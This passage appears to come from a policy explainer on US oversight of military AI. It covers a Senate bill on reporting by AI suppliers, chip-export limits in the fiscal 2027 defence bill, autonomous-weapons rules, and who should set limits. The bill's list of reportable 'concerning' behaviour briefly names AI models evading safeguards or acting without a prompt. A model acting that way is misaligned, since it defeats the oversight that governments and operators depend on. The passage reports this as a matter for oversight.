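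In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a bill to increase oversight of the companies that supply frontier models (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Within 180 days of the bill's passage, the Pentagon would have to write reporting rules for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. The companies would disclose who has access to their models' parameters, any theft or sabotage, and "concerning" behaviour such as evading safeguards or acting without a prompt. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident and seven days to report a serious flaw in a model. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

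Whether a deal qualifies could depend on whether the Pentagon measures its value by its ceiling or by the money committed. OpenAI's 2025 agreement would have qualified only by its ceiling.

Banks and Gillibrand gave different reasons for the bill. Banks warned that adversaries are working to steal American technology and said the bill would protect the country's "critical AI advantage". Gillibrand said the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI without "commonsense guardrails". Their shared support for the bill suggests that rivalry can be a reason to watch AI companies more closely as well as to buy from them faster. The bill would give the Pentagon more information about its suppliers without revealing to the suppliers or the public how the Pentagon uses the models.

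### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

The fiscal 2027 bill is not yet law. The House passed its version on 22 July 2026, and the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December. The House released a version the same day, but Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two chambers had still not agreed on everything. The House could vote that week, and the bill would then need the Senate's approval and the president's signature.

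The December text is far tougher on chips than the previous year's act. In 2025 lawmakers left out the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority in buying advanced chips. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) described the omission as a lobbying win for Nvidia. Three chip measures in the new text gained support after the revelations about Jensen Huang and Megaspeed, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). They would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, make companies track their chips to prevent smuggling, and press allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment.

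Chris McGuire, the former official who commented on the November rule, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the bill would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. The Bureau of Industry and Security already presumes it will deny licenses for one Blackwell chip, the B200. The ban would prevent the administration from changing its mind, as it did over the H20 and the H200. The bill would also require the Commerce Department to license remote access to AI chips.

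The presence of chip controls and military AI in one bill is weak evidence that either causes the other. Congress uses the defence bill to pass many kinds of measures, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also covers forests and water projects.

The most detailed proposal on autonomous weapons came from the Senate Armed Services Committee in June. The committee wanted to write "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the Pentagon's review process into law, so that a defence secretary could no longer drop them by memo. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and stop it, and the weapon would have to record how it selected its targets. The committee's version may be stricter than the directive, because the requirement that operators be able to intervene, if read strictly, could rule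 out a drone that attacks after losing its radio link.

The committee also proposed collecting reports on failures and near misses, and banning AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. It did not include a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. Much of the work would fall to the Pentagon's independent testing office, whose budget the administration wanted to cut by two thirds. The Arms Control Association reports that the committee also largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them.

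Its surveillance provisions were less specific than those in other Democratic senators' bills. This gap matters because the fiscal 2026 act also put few limits on the use of purchased data.

The House committee was more interested in speed. A subcommittee's draft included a framework for rapidly deploying AI models and an update to policy on autonomous systems, according to the House Armed Services Committee. The Senate Armed Services Committee wanted contractors to justify any restrictions on technical data, such as the information soldiers need to repair equipment. A usage policy for a model is a different kind of restriction, but it raises a similar concern to the senators' about how much control a supplier keeps after a sale. Congress can still change or drop provisions like these until both chambers pass the same text.

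Lawmakers also disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. One Senate bill defines it as a weapon that can "identify, select, or engage targets" without further human involvement, while the Pentagon's directive requires a weapon to both select and engage targets. Because of the word "or", the bill could cover a tank whose sensors identify enemy vehicles, even if a soldier always fires the gun. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon should update its existing definitions instead of starting again.

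### Who should decide

People who want elected leaders and military commanders to set the limits usually argue first from accountability. Voters can remove a president, and a court martial can try an officer, but neither has any power over a chief executive who misjudges a threat. Commanders also have classified intelligence that a supplier may never see. And soldiers can train more easily for one set of rules than for a different set for each company's model.

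However, the executive branch writes much of the law that it promises to follow. The Pentagon wrote Directive 3000.09, the attorney general approves the surveillance procedures, and government lawyers interpret both, often in secret. From 2006, the National Security Agency collected Americans' phone records in bulk under a secret interpretation of the Patriot Act that a special court repeatedly approved. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that the act had never authorised the programme. A supplier with an all-lawful-uses clause in 2010 would have had no good grounds to object. The courts and Congress did correct the error, but only after nine years and a leak by Edward Snowden.

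Congress could set limits that apply to every supplier and to open-weight models the military runs itself, and those limits would remain in force after a change of president. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) calls for Congress to set limits in the fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Field's *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (2026) interprets both chambers' bills as partly an effort to check the Pentagon's power over policy. Congress could also define "supply chain risk," a term two courts have interpreted very differently.

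The main objection to relying on Congress is that it is slow. AI models change every few months, while the law on buying personal data has barely changed since the House voted on the issue in 2024. A president can also veto limits on his own power, and most members of Congress know little about classified programmes. The annual defence bill partly solves the problem of speed, since Congress nearly always passes it and can revise its rules each year. But the current text is more than 4,000 pages long, so members may vote for or against it without thinking much about AI.

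Developers can act much sooner. OpenAI and the Pentagon rewrote their surveillance terms within days of the first criticism. Developers also know better than almost anyone how their models fail. And companies in a free market can normally decline to sell a product for a use they think is dangerous.

But private companies can use the same freedom to make decisions that belong to governments. In 2022 Elon Musk refused, by his own account, to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet. Someone who likes Anthropic's limits may not like another company's, and the public often cannot read the contract. Developers reply that they are only declining a sale, which leaves the Pentagon free to buy elsewhere. That argument is good when several models are comparable, but much weaker when one company's model is far ahead or the military already depends on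 it in a war.

International agreement is the only one of these approaches that could also bind China, and it has worked before. The United States and China both belong to a 1995 protocol that bans blinding laser weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

An agreement on autonomous weapons would be hard to verify. A drone that waits for a human's approval can be physically identical to one that does not, and a software update can turn one into the other after the inspectors leave. Promises about nuclear launch depend less on inspection, because each government has its own reasons to fear a launch by mistake. A general losing a drone battle has much less reason to keep a human involved.

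### The problem of rivals without limits

A country that limits its autonomous weapons could lose a war to an enemy that doesn't. Suppose American drones need a human's approval to attack and Chinese drones don't. If China jammed all the radio links over the Taiwan Strait, its own drones would keep fighting while the American ones circled or returned to base, and an American commander might lose even with better drones.

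Governments have abandoned limits that a rival did not accept. In 2025, five countries that border Russia (Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania) announced that they would leave the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which Russia had never joined.

The jamming example does not apply to limits on domestic surveillance. It supports autonomy only in particular places, such as a stretch of sea with few civilians, and a narrow exception would cover those. The United States already accepts limits that some of its enemies ignore, including the bans on torture and chemical weapons, partly because allies are more willing to fight alongside a country that respects those limits.

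China might also accept some limits. In 2018 it told UN negotiators that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined these so narrowly that the ban would cover only weapons that nobody could switch off once started, which few armies would want. Washington would be unwise to rely on that statement, but could treat it as an opening for talks.

Congress could also make a limit conditional. For example, it could forbid fully autonomous attacks on people but let the president lift the ban if a rival fielded weapons capable of them. This would meet most of the objection, but it would give the president an incentive to conclude that a rival had fielded such weapons. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a Soviet lead in long-range missiles, but that lead turned out not to exist. Congress could guard against a similar mistake by requiring the president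 to show the evidence to its intelligence committees before lifting the ban.
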